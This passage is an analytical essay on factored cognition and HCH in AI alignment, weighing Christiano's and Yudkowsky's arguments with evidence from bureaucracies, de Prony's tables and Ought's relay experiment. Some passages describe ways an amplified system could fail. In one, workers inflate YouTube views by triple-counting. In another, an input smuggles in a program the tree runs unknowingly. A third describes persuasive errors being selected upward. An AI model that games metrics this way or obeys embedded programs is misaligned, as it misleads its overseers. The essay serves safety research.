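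The worst case is a rule that works for no reason anyone can state. Christiano's example fills in a large table of numbers by maximising a mathematical quantity under constraints, and reads its forecast off one cell. The forecasts are good, so the other cells probably mean something too, but the team has to discover what. He thought a careful Bayesian could do it, because one interpretation of the table might explain both the constraints and the success of the forecasts, and would be simpler than two separate explanations. He called this discussion "pretty speculative". He was much more worried about opaque methods that "just work" than about programs that design other programs. He was tentatively optimistic about the latter, since a team that understands the designer also understands the reasons for trusting its design.

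Some human skills are opaque in the same way. If a scientist's skill at some task works only on the full inputs she trained on, she can't use it to answer small questions. Christiano accepts that the group would lose this skill and have to relearn it from data. He cares about whether people who never trained for the task would still be universal.

I think the weakest part of the argument is what it requires of each worker. Christiano doesn't expect a team to be universal if its members can receive arbitrary complex inputs, because some inputs will make people behave badly. He would therefore restrict each worker's inputs to a range she can handle sensibly. But he also notes that this restriction cuts workers off from knowledge and skills they can use only on large inputs. A context small enough to be safe might leave a worker below the threshold, and he has no proof that any size is both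 safe and sufficient.

### The forecast

Christiano told Yudkowsky that the obvious way to settle their disagreement was to run the experiment. In the 2018 comments, he saw a good chance that moderate training could teach people to break even a task like inventing Hessian-free optimisation (Yudkowsky's test case, a technique for training neural networks) into tiny pieces. He meant a "fair" division, in which people don't act as mere transistors, and he expected good demonstrations within about one to two years if such a division was possible.

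He didn't expect complete demonstrations on the hardest tasks. Some demonstrations would have to wait until machine learning could automate part of the work. In others, ordinary people would stand in for parts of the tree, and the group would work out a part in full only when a sceptic challenged it.

Two years later, somebody asked whether the demonstrations had happened, and one commenter answered, "I think not." Christiano said progress had been reasonable on easier problems, including some in physics, but "much slower than I had hoped". His views had changed mostly about people, institutions and getting things done, but he said others should naturally update differently. He invited the questioner to come back in another year and count it as further evidence if things didn't look much better even on the easy problems.

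The missed forecast is evidence mainly against the practical claim that people can learn to divide hard problems with moderate training, because he expected to see this within two years. It is weak evidence about what a tree of 10³⁰ workers could do. Slow institutions could explain some of the delay, but so could problems that don't divide easily, and the outcome alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

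## The objection that no one in the group would understand

Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name something that a crowd of short-lived workers couldn't do. Yudkowsky's answer in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* is inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks. Each of his workers lives for a day and can get from arithmetic to algebra by evening, but the next worker starts from arithmetic again.

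Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to reduce its error. Hessian-free optimisation works out how far to move the weights in each direction using second derivatives, which measure how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is too big to store for a large network, so the method only computes the table's effect on one chosen direction at a time.

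Yudkowsky admitted that his example, Hessian-free optimisation, was slightly obsolete, since nobody used it any more by 2018. He chose it because it has no obvious metaphor. You can explain a second derivative as acceleration, but he doubted that any metaphor could explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone without calculus to use it in an engineering design. Even if one existed, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

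Yudkowsky doesn't number his steps, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A group can invent Hessian-free optimisation only if some worker understands it or the group as a whole does. (A blind search might stumble on the formulas, but somebody would have to recognise them.)
2. No worker can understand it, because nobody gets that far from arithmetic in a day.
3. So if the group succeeds, the group understands something that no one in it understands.
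4. When that happens, the workers are human transistors.

So the group either fails or succeeds in the way that the substantive version of the hypothesis rules out. Yudkowsky compares the worker to "an immortal dog that's been trained to operate a Turing machine".

### The room and the bureaucracy

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagines a man who knows only English and sits in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters, and passes those back. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle argued that running the right program is not enough for understanding, since the man runs the program and still understands no Chinese.

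According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Some defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two minds, and that the English-speaking one would have no access to what the other knows.

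Yudkowsky accepts the systems reply, and that is why he worries. If the room understands Chinese and the man doesn't, the man can't express his own taste in restaurant orders. The worry remains even if Searle is right and the room only behaves as if it understood, because the restaurant would still send the same food.

Anatoly Dneprov's story *The Game* (1961) uses a crowd instead of one man. A stadium full of mathematics students pass numbers to each other according to simple rules, and learn afterwards that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. When Yudkowsky asked what a large group of workers would look like in practice, Christiano described people who live for a single day and route messages, none of whom has any concept of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and said Christiano found the term amusing and perhaps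 not inappropriate.

### Why good intentions need understanding

Christiano wants the finished system to be safe, but Yudkowsky doesn't think it would automatically inherit the good intentions of the people in it, because a person's good intentions apply only to things she understands. If you train many good and moral people to operate the parts of a Turing machine, their goodness doesn't pass into whatever the machine computes. Letting them write a different symbol when they think they should doesn't help, because they can't tell whether the Hessian-free optimisation they are carrying out is being used for good or evil. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views, gives a more everyday example. The operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, so one group of workers proposes increasing the number of views. A second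 group, which doesn't know what the views are for, competently increases the number by counting every view three times.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that good parts must make a good system. In his view, a system goes wrong when an optimisation process inside it pushes it towards bad behaviour. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning workers could still carry out a harmful optimisation, "and then we're back to square one". He traced the disagreement to whether cognitive work can be decomposed. The safety argument can't be used to settle that question because it depends on the answer.

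The group might also run a computation that no worker understands without anyone planning it. *Prize for probable problems* reports that Christiano, who had offered money for criticisms of his approach, paid $3,000 for this point by a commenter called eric_langlois. Workers with pointers can together run any Turing machine, so an input could contain a program, and the group might execute it even though each worker saw only a harmless fragment. Showing each worker less makes her harder to manipulate, but it probably also makes it harder for the group to notice what it is running.

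### Understanding in layers

The last step in the dilemma is the weakest. A group can understand more than any of its members without reducing them to transistors, because each member may understand one layer of the problem and know what they need from the next.

Hessian-free optimisation divides quite well in this way. Write w for the weights, g(w) for the gradient (the list of slopes at w) and H for the Hessian. Near the current weights, the error often looks roughly like a bowl, and the step d that leads to the bottom of the bowl solves

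H d = −g

With a million weights, H has 10¹² entries. The conjugate gradient method, an older technique for solving such equations, never needs to see them. It needs only the product of H with one direction v after another, and for a small number ε,

H v ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w)) / ε

which takes two gradients, a subtraction and a division.

The worker who runs the conjugate gradient method doesn't need to know that H has anything to do with neural networks. The worker who supplies H v needs to know that curvature is the rate at which a slope changes, and she can ask others for the slopes. Suppose the function is x³, and someone tells her that its slope is 12 at x = 2 and 12.1203 at x = 2.01. She subtracts, divides by 0.01 and gets 12.03, close to the second derivative of 12 at x = 2. She has used only arithmetic, but she can say what she measured and why anyone would want it. A third worker knows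 that the aim is to reach the bottom of the bowl, but may be unable to do either calculation.

None of them understands the whole method, and none is much like the dog. But each layer has to fit into a day, and in Yudkowsky's example learning algebra already takes the whole day. Somebody has to compute the gradients of a network, which normally takes calculus, so better teaching materials would have to prepare that worker within a day. The division above was also easy to write down because the method already exists, whereas Yudkowsky asked how the workers would invent it.

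The history of Hessian-free optimisation gives some support to both sides. Magnus Hestenes and Eduard Stiefel published the conjugate gradient method in 1952, long before anyone trained a deep network. Barak Pearlmutter published a fast, exact way to multiply a vector by a network's Hessian in 1994, and in 2010 James Martens showed that Hessian-free optimisation could train deep networks that had been hard to train before. No single person invented all the pieces, but Martens had a working grasp of each, which he probably could not have acquired in a day, starting from arithmetic.

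Still, combining pieces takes less knowledge than inventing them. A worker could read that one technique finds the bottom of a bowl if you can multiply by H, and that another multiplies by H in the time it takes to compute two gradients. She might well suggest using them together without being able to derive either. But she would have to receive both descriptions on the same day, along with the information that curvature makes training slow. If the group knows 10,000 techniques, there are about 50 million pairs she could have received instead.

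### Whether a group can understand what no member does

Philosophers found a similar problem in ordinary science. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig discusses a physics paper with 99 authors, who measured the lifetime of charm particles. No one author could have done all the work, and some wouldn't have known how the team got a given number in the paper. Hardwig saw two possible ways to describe this. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, by relying on colleagues who do, or it is the team that knows, which preserves the old idea that whoever knows a thing must have the evidence and understand it.

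Unlike Yudkowsky's workers, the physicists presumably all knew what a particle's lifetime is and what their conclusion meant, even though each of them lacked much of the evidence. Somebody who has just learned algebra can't understand the conclusion of a paper on Hessian-free optimisation. Hardwig's example is therefore good evidence that people can divide up the grounds for a claim, but much weaker evidence that they can divide up the work of understanding it.

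Alexander Bird goes further in *Social Knowing* (2010), arguing that a scientific community can know something nobody currently has in mind, such as a published result that its discoverer has forgotten, as long as people who need it can find it. Jennifer Lackey objects in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021) that such knowledge can't guide what the group does if no member is aware of it. Her objection is close to Yudkowsky's point about good intentions. In a tree of workers, a worker with a decision to make can ask a sub-question and get the forgotten result back, which partly answers the objection. But she has to know that there is something to ask about and be able to use the reply.

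Understanding is harder to distribute across a group than knowledge, because it usually involves seeing how facts fit together. Kenneth Boyd, in *Group Understanding* (2021), distinguishes a deflationary account, on which a group understands something if and only if most or all of its members do, from an inflationary account, on which the group's understanding doesn't depend solely on theirs. On the deflationary account, Yudkowsky's workers don't understand as a group, because they don't understand individually. That settles very little for an engineer, who needs the network trained however philosophers define understanding.

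A test based on abilities is more useful. Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016), which is about individuals, ties understanding why something is so to being able to follow an explanation of it, give one in your own words, and draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the reasons are a little different. These abilities are reasonable answers to Christiano's question about what one person can do with knowledge that a group can't.

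Suppose the error curves downwards in some direction, so that the bowl has no bottom. The conjugate gradient method can then break down. Students in a stadium would go on passing numbers and produce nonsense, unless whoever wrote their rules had foreseen the problem. In a layered group, the worker running the method can see that one of her products has the wrong sign, and report that her method assumes a bowl. Someone else then has to realise that the group needs a different description of the curvature, such as the substitute for the Hessian that Martens used, which never gives downward curvature. No member has all of the ability Hills describes, but the group has it, rather than just members who each understand something, if reports like hers reliably reach people who can act on them.

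### A week or ten minutes

How thick a layer can be depends on how long each worker has. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the critic who accepted Christiano's one-week scientists but doubted the ten-minute ones guessed that a newcomer might need a day or two to absorb what everyone else had found. In a five-day week, that leaves at least three days for new work. Half an hour is too short to absorb the knowledge, so it would have to be spread across human transistors, and the critic thought that kind of thinking was unsafe. The critic's analogy was the alchemists in a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, whose thinking is limited by the length of a life and who partly get around this by distilling what they learn for their successors.

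By this estimate, Yudkowsky's workers would run out of time just as they caught up, or a day earlier. So the critic, though fairly optimistic about periods of weeks, gives some support to the dilemma at the length Yudkowsky chose. The critic was also talking about scientists, who start out knowing much more than arithmetic.

But the day or two was only a guess, and the critic hadn't thought carefully about the ten-minute threshold either. Another commenter could easily imagine a scientist who spends the entire week digesting earlier work and then vanishes before adding anything. Christiano's proposal to split a theory between workers would avoid relying on either estimate, because each worker would catch up only on her own layer and its neighbours. Even a day might be enough if those layers stay small as the theory grows, but a week will eventually be too short if each new discovery changes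 what every worker needs to know.

### Ants in a colony

*Paul's research agenda FAQ* discusses a problem much like Yudkowsky's, in which copies of a person who doesn't know calculus must work out how to build a rocket. Zhu calls the usual tree of questions and answers "weak" HCH. In "strong" HCH, the workers can also talk to each other directly and read from and write to a shared memory. Zhu thinks building the rocket sounds difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH. The shared memory would hold the accumulated knowledge, and the workers would carry out the work of a higher-level cognitive system "much like ants in an ant colony". Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about the details.

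Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this supports his point, since an ant doesn't know what its colony is doing. Zhu's list of open problems, which the FAQ attributes to Christiano, includes whether people can safely decompose every task that matters "without effectively implementing an aligned AGI built out of human transistors". So in mid-2018, Christiano's side considered the dilemma unsolved.

The FAQ also has an argument that enough time can make up for a lack of intelligence. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years, and that each drop of 20 points makes the work take 100 times as long. Somebody with an IQ of 120 would then need

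2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years

The workers Yudkowsky doubted, who have an IQ of 90, would need about two trillion years at the same rate. The rate can't hold at every level of ability, because Christiano thinks that chimpanzees could never succeed. More importantly, the person in this calculation lives through all two billion years and keeps what she learns. The argument might persuade someone who thinks the workers aren't clever enough, but it doesn't address the objection that a day is too short.

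So the dilemma doesn't prove that a crowd of day-long workers can't invent Hessian-free optimisation, because no one in the crowd has to understand the whole method. But wherever two layers meet, someone has to understand enough of both to notice when they don't fit. And before there are any layers, someone has to work out where to divide the problem, in a day and with no finished method to copy. Neither Christiano's replies nor the FAQ explains how a worker would do this.

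Christiano's proposed experiment wouldn't have used the Hessian-free example, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought he could demonstrate tasks that looked even harder to him, but he didn't know Yudkowsky's view well enough to say which tasks Yudkowsky would consider harder.

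## What firms and bureaucracies show about dividing mental work

People divided hard calculations among near-strangers long before anyone thought of dividing them among copies of one person. In the early 1790s France was adopting decimal measures, including a right angle of 100 degrees instead of 90, so it needed new trigonometric tables. The engineer Gaspard de Prony got the job of producing them, along with tables of logarithms larger and more precise than any that existed. He realized that he wouldn't live long enough to finish with the usual methods.

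In an 1824 address, *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony recalls opening Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on pin-making and deciding to manufacture logarithms the same way. He set up three groups. Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers. The third group, of seventy or eighty people, only had to write legibly, add and subtract. On each 100-line sheet, the second group filled in the first line and someone in the third group filled in the other 99. They did every calculation twice. By de Prony's count, they produced about 2.3 million numbers in under two years, and at most about 1 percent of those came from formulas.

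### Logarithms by addition

De Prony used what mathematicians call the method of differences. The English mathematician Charles Babbage later built a machine to carry it out, and in a letter about the machine, Babbage mentions a table it made from the formula x² + x + 41. A person can make the same table without ever seeing the formula:

| x | Value | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
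| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 71 | 12 | 2 |

The first difference is the gap between one value and the next. The second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next, and for this formula it is always 2. A worker who gets only the top line adds 41 and 2 to find the next value, 43, and adds 2 and 2 to find the next first difference, 4. She then adds 43 and 4 to get 47, and continues this way down the page. A supervisor who knows the formula can check the worker's result from the last line alone, because at x = 5 the formula gives 25 + 5 + 41 = 71. If the worker had written 7 instead of 6 as the first difference at x = 2, she would have ended on 74.

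Sines and logarithms don't have a constant second difference, but they can be approximated over a short stretch by using more columns of differences and restarting periodically from new values. The planners had to work out how many digits to supply, because an error in the starting second difference grows 4,950-fold after 100 lines. The people doing the additions couldn't have worked this out from their own sheets. *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre* (Roegel, 2011) reconstructs the reasoning for the sines, which de Prony wanted correct to 22 decimal places. De Prony called for 25 places in the first differences, 26 in the second, and up to 34 in the highest.

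So people with very little context contributed to a result that none of them could have produced or even understood, but experts who saw the whole problem had divided the work beforehand. The third group worked mechanically, and Babbage proposed to replace them with his engine, which would have cut the 96 people he counted to 12. De Prony noticed that the workers with the least intelligence produced the sheets with the fewest errors, which makes sense if the work required no understanding. The middle group is closer to what Ought had in mind, since they knew what their numbers meant and could check the results they got back without having chosen the formulas. But they were also experienced mathematicians who stayed with the project.

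The division was probably less tidy than de Prony made it sound. From payrolls and the surviving sheets, Roegel estimates that there were never more than 20 or 25 computers at once. He also finds that the instructions left a lot unspecified, even for additions and subtractions. For one table the written plan called for a single starting value, and the computers' sheets have three. Roegel suspects that de Prony understood how much he had left open only when it was too late to do anything about it. (The full tables never appeared in print as planned.)

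### When a problem divides well

A worker could fill in one of de Prony's sheets without knowing what was written on the others. Few problems divide into parts that independent, but Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on psychology and computing, described a weaker kind of independence in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those within each part.

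His example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, they even out between the cubicles in a room within hours, but between rooms they take days. You can therefore study one room over a few hours and ignore the rest, and over several days you need only the average temperatures of the other rooms. Problems with this kind of structure are good candidates for division, because each worker can work alone for a while and then needs only a summary of what the others have done.

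Rafael Harth, who has written a series of essays on factored cognition, reaches a similar conclusion by considering the person who asks the question. He proposes that solving a subproblem differs from just thinking about the problem for an hour in the length of the answer, counting only what matters for the whole problem. A good subproblem has an answer that can be used without understanding the complexity behind it. After an hour of thought about a chess position, you have dozens of half-connected impressions that nobody could summarise briefly. If you ask instead how good one particular bishop move is, the answer may be that it's terrible, and you can forget all the analysis that led to it.

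Harth uses software to show how much effort dividing work can save. If an amateur can write 50 lines of correct code in an hour, then 900,000 lines should take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for 100 amateurs working 30 hours a week. He thinks this estimate is too low by a factor of at least 20, because each line gets harder to write as the system around it grows. But if the system splits into three parts with simple interfaces, each team's job is barely harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program. Harth adds that real systems rarely split so cleanly, and that finding the split is part of the work.

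By this standard the logarithm sheets were excellent subproblems. A finished sheet is long, but nobody using it has to think about the 99 additions that went into each column. The chess example is less clear-cut. Suppose the bishop move is terrible because it exposes a weakness around the king, and the same weakness ruins five other moves. Someone who is told only that the bishop move is terrible has to rediscover the weakness for each of the other five. So a short answer is good only if the details it leaves out don't matter elsewhere, and the worker who writes the answer can't always know that.

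### How people choose where to cut

In *Humans Select Subgoals That Balance Immediate and Future Cognitive Costs*, Binder, Mattar and colleagues (2025) studied how individuals divide a problem for themselves. Participants had to fill the silhouette of a tower exactly, using four shapes of virtual block. They couldn't move a block after placing it, so a careless start could leave a gap that no block would fit. A subgoal was a rectangular piece of the tower to build next.

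They also simulated planners that score a subgoal g as

U(g) = P(g) − λC(g)

where P is the share of the tower that the subgoal completes, C is the number of arrangements a search program has to examine to build it, and λ sets how much weight that effort gets. Over 500 towers, a planner that just took the best-scoring next piece hit a dead end 68 percent of the time. A planner that also considered the piece after that did so only 17 percent of the time. Looking ahead wasn't cheap, though, since it meant scoring about 1,141 possible subgoals instead of 111.

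People were fairly good at judging which subgoals would be easier to plan. When Binder and colleagues offered people two subgoals of equal size, participants picked the one that was easier to plan 73 percent of the time. They took about seven seconds, less than earlier participants had needed to plan even one of the subgoals. When the two options required about the same immediate effort, models that included later effort predicted people's choices better than the model that included only immediate effort, though much about the choices remained unexplained. About a quarter of participants said they rarely or never considered later effort.

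These puzzles were small enough for one person to see whole. A worker in Ought's tree who receives one rectangle and not the rest of the tower is in the same position as the short-sighted planner. Someone above her can look ahead for her, but only if enough of the tower fits into that person's context. If the tower is small enough for every worker to see, the extra work of looking ahead is not a great obstacle, because a tree can spread the scoring of a thousand candidates over a thousand workers.

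### Scarce interfaces

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several startups, thinks that people are bad at finding good ways to split a problem that nobody has split before. In 2022 he wrote a one-sided attack on factored cognition, which he described as his gut reaction and not his considered view. He thinks large organisations work so badly mainly because good interfaces are scarce. Anyone who could reliably split new problems could make a great deal of money, so businesses have probably tried to learn how and failed.

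It's also hard to tell who has done a good job in a field you don't know. Hiring a judge doesn't solve this problem, because if you can't tell an expert from a prestigious fake, you probably can't pick a good judge either. Wentworth concludes that some mental work can't be delegated, however many assistants are available.

Wentworth's everyday example is a contract drawn up by a business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. He expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to do much better than the pair. He compares this to a test proposed by Ajeya Cotra, another AI researcher, in which a non-expert and a knowledgeable AI model try to match a human expert. He thinks the outcome is predictable because lawyers and clients have been running the same experiment for centuries.

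The example is persuasive about what goes wrong. Suppose the owner would have to rebuild her production line if a certain supplier pulled out. She doesn't mention it because she doesn't know that a contract could protect her, and the lawyer doesn't ask because he doesn't know that her machines fit only one supplier's parts. One person would have to know both facts to see that the contract should cover this risk. But Wentworth doesn't measure how much worse the pair's contract is than one written by someone with both kinds of knowledge. Owners keep paying lawyers, so the pair's contract must usually be better than what the owner would write alone. One commenter suggested that the problem in these cases is how little information two human brains can pass to each other, which may not limit machines in the same way.

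Another commenter objected that companies obviously do divide their work, and that nearly all startups sold for more than $100 million have over 100 employees. Wentworth agreed that plenty of problems divide, and mentioned assembly lines himself. He thinks a defender of factored cognition needs much more than that, because the whole effort fails if even one crucial subproblem can't be divided without losing something important. If a project has 100 subproblems, and each has an independent 99 percent chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is

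0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

This is too pessimistic for most organisations, which can find a way around the difficult piece or assign it to one good person for a year. A tree of 15-minute workers can also look for a way around, but it can't assign anyone for a year. Wentworth's argument is therefore quite strong against the strict version of the hypothesis and much weaker against versions that give workers weeks.

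### Engineers who have to know each other's jobs

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had spent years on engineering projects, has a similar complaint. He grants that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could. In his experience, this works because the ten constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the same material. He doesn't believe you could replace them with 100 people who each have a tenth of the time.

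Byrnes often read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, worked on algorithms, and pinned down what the customer needed, even though he wasn't the best person at most of these jobs. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was a different algorithm, but a laser worker given a self-contained question about lasers will look for a better laser. At other times a chip looked inadequate only because the team had misunderstood what the customer wanted. In Simon's terms, the parts of such a device interact too strongly to be worked on separately for long, and nobody knows in advance which interaction will matter.

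Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the best-known account of the drawbacks of adding people in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In one of his examples, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter of it takes them two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate is right, they have two months left to do nine person-months of work, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them. The other two do two person-months of work, which leaves seven for five people to do in the last month. That doesn't count the work they lose by dividing the job five ways instead of three.

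People also have to talk to each other, and n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five people have 10 possible conversations and 50 people have 1,225. In a tree, each worker deals only with the worker above and the workers below, so Ought's tree of 1,010,101 workers has 1,010,100 links instead of about 510 billion. But the workers can't have any of the other conversations, including the one in which the laser engineer finds out that the algorithm could change.

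One of Wentworth's commenters guessed from a handful of projects, mostly in programming, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size, so that 100 people do as much as ten working at full efficiency. He called this a crackpot model, and it can't be trusted far beyond 100 people. If it held for Ought's tree, the million workers would do about 250 hours of useful work in their 15 minutes. That is roughly six weeks of work for one person, compared with 126 years if output grew in proportion to team size.

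Better interfaces can change these numbers. Brooks originally wanted every programmer to see every part of the system. David Parnas, a computer scientist, had argued in 1972 that each part should instead hide one design decision from the others. If a small indexing program is divided by processing step, he showed, a change in how it stores text affects nearly every part. If one part hides the storage, only that part has to change. Brooks conceded in the 1995 edition of his book that Parnas had been right. So people can discover better ways to divide a problem, and others can copy them. But applying Parnas's rule to a new system requires guessing which decisions are likely to change, and that takes a fair amount of knowledge about the whole system.

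In Ought's relay experiment in late 2018, the workers had to decide how to divide the work themselves. Programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical programming puzzles that would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone, and passed on their notes and code. The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four, in a total of 48 hours of work. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that nobody found in their ten-minute turn. Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than people working alone, since it hadn't made a rigorous comparison and players might improve with practice.

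### What copies of one person would change

Wentworth thinks that anyone who had worked at a real company would have expected the relay to fail. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who is himself sceptical of HCH, replied that Wentworth was generalising too quickly from human institutions to trees of copies. Unlike the employees of a company, copies of one person share the same interests, and an idealised tree has unlimited labour for coordination, which no company has.

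Dai's argument about interests comes from economics. Suppose a monopolist can make a drug for $4 and charges everyone $10. A patient who would pay $7 goes without, although both would gain from a sale at any price between $4 and $7. If the seller cared about the patient's welfare as much as her own profit, she would sell it to the patient. Dai says that economists' theories of firms and market failures all depend on conflicts like this. Without such conflicts, most of the inefficiency would disappear, and it would be hard to explain why people work in big hierarchies instead of contracting with each other.

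Economists have also studied organizations whose members have no conflicts of interest. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972) is about groups whose members all want the same thing but know different things, and for whom communication takes time and effort. Such a team can still make worse decisions than one person who knew everything. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) derives a hierarchy without any conflict of interest. Because learning takes effort, most workers learn to handle the common problems and pass the unusual ones up to a few specialists.

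But both theories depend on talking or learning being expensive, so they don't answer Dai's other point. Somebody with unlimited free labour could do any amount of either. The difficulty is that a factored tree lacks time within each context. Even if a million helpers prepare a worker's briefing, she still has only 15 minutes to read it.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, added further differences. He thinks people in typical bureaucracies don't seem to care much about the bureaucracy's purpose. A company also has to teach its way of working to every employee, whereas one AI model would fill every position in the tree, so an elaborate protocol for cooperation would take the same effort to develop for a billion workers as for ten. Because the trees multiply in size with every round of training, they could become far larger than human bureaucracies and use strategies unavailable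 to any of them. Shah also gives some weight to the rules that governments and the public impose on large organisations but that small teams can ignore.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but said that if this advantage was what would make a tree work, proposals should focus on it and people should already be testing it on humans. The argument from size didn't persuade him, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and any idea can be defended by saying that things might change completely at an untried scale. On motives, he pointed out that most of these schemes train the model to imitate people, so it would pick up their habits too. Shah was instead picturing a model about as competent as a human that simply tries to do its task.

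Shah had also expected the relay to go badly. Before anyone had played, he predicted that one of the puzzles would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone, or more than 250 hours, and might never be solved. He would have been much more hopeful about 30-minute turns, even on somewhat harder puzzles. The result is therefore evidence against the view that ten-minute turns are plenty, but it does little to show whether Shah or Wentworth is right.

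Shah's and Wentworth's views were closer than Wentworth's essay suggests. Shah thought a group of copies of himself would do far better than one, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of copies of himself would do far better than he does alone, but he expected a large group of them to solve the problem mainly by not using most of its members. They still disagreed about whether a small team's advantage would last as the team grew, and neither had evidence about copies.

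### Prices among friends

Wentworth's deeper answer to Dai is that organisations need more than the right incentives. They also have to work out whose contribution mattered and what everything costs, which people don't know even when they agree completely about goals. He had worked at startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing and didn't try to grab credit, and they still had plenty of coordination problems.

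A price can help even then, because it carries information. Friedrich Hayek's example, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is a shortage of tin. When the price goes up, people all over the world use less tin, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price hides complexity about as well as anything can, since it sums up the state of the whole tin market for each buyer in one number.

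One commenter had seen the same thing in a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do, until they replaced the rules with a charge. Anyone could do anything, but had to pay the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of catching Covid. Each person could then see, in dollars, how much risk an evening out posed to the others, and most of the negotiation went away. The charge wasn't meant to stop cheating, because the housemates trusted one another to report honestly.

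Dai agreed that prices do this. He added that selfish people also have a reason to misstate what something is worth to them, so some good trades never happen, and that finding out the true costs in detail might not be a problem for a tree with free labour. The Covid charge gives some support to both Wentworth and Dai. The housemates had shared goals and still wasted hours every week, as Wentworth would predict. But once somebody had thought of a good interface, it took almost no effort to run, and a tree that found one like it could use it everywhere. Wentworth's startups are weaker evidence than they look, because they had shared goals without free labour, and Dai was asking about both together.

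### Mistakes that persuade

Wentworth's other answer has no close counterpart among the housemates. Suppose a worker far down the tree ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, and argues for it. If the argument is gripping enough, the worker above passes the message on, whether or not it's true. In a big enough tree this will happen many times, and the messages that reach the top will be the ones workers find hardest not to pass on.

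If workers in Ought's tree each receive 100 answers and always pass on the most gripping one, an answer that gets through three levels of workers is the most gripping of 1,000,000. This can happen without any dishonesty, since everyone is just passing on what seems most important. The extreme case is Christiano's viral answer, which takes over everyone who reads it, but Wentworth's version needs only ordinary human judgement and many attempts. Wentworth's version also reverses Shah's argument about size, because a larger tree searches more thoroughly for persuasive mistakes.

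How bad this gets depends on whether workers can tell a good argument from a gripping one. If they can, the same process selects for good arguments, and size becomes an advantage again. One commenter suggested letting the workers run experiments to rule out some of the bad ideas, and Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about that. He also thought copies of himself might be all right without experiments, because they would know to look out for the problem. But he distrusted this thought, since most people probably believe a society of copies of themselves would run better than the real one.

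Another commenter argued that a tree could devote more than 99 percent of its effort to checking. Instead of dividing the question, the person at the top could send it unaltered to many independent teams, have other teams criticise their work, and let workers ask what she meant whenever a question was ambiguous. Real bureaucracies can't pay for that much redundancy, so the comparison with them might show that such a tree is wasteful, but not that it would give wrong answers.

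Wentworth replied that checkers find only the mistakes they know how to look for. If nobody in the tree knows that an important question is missing, adding more critics won't reveal it. He admitted that one person thinking alone has the same limitation. That weakens his reply considerably, because the hypothesis only requires the tree to do about as well as a person with more time. Blind spots count against dividing the work only if dividing it makes them worse. It does in the example of the contract with the lawyer, since one person who knew both the law and the machines would have noticed the problem with the supplier.

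### What shared goals would fix

If everyone in an organisation wanted the same thing, nobody would exaggerate their own contribution, pad a budget or withhold information from a rival department. Managers would no longer avoid hiring people who might compete with them for influence, a habit Wentworth mentions as one reason real firms may have too few coordinators. Much supervision would also become unnecessary. These are large improvements, and Dai and Shah are right that evidence from ordinary bureaucracies makes a tree of copies look worse than it should.

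Some bad habits would become weaker but not disappear. Wentworth expects even well-meaning people to reflexively play down evidence against their own answer, or to blame someone else's sub-question when a prediction fails. A model trained to imitate people might do the same. Training could perhaps remove these habits, and changing one model would be much easier than changing 10,000 employees.

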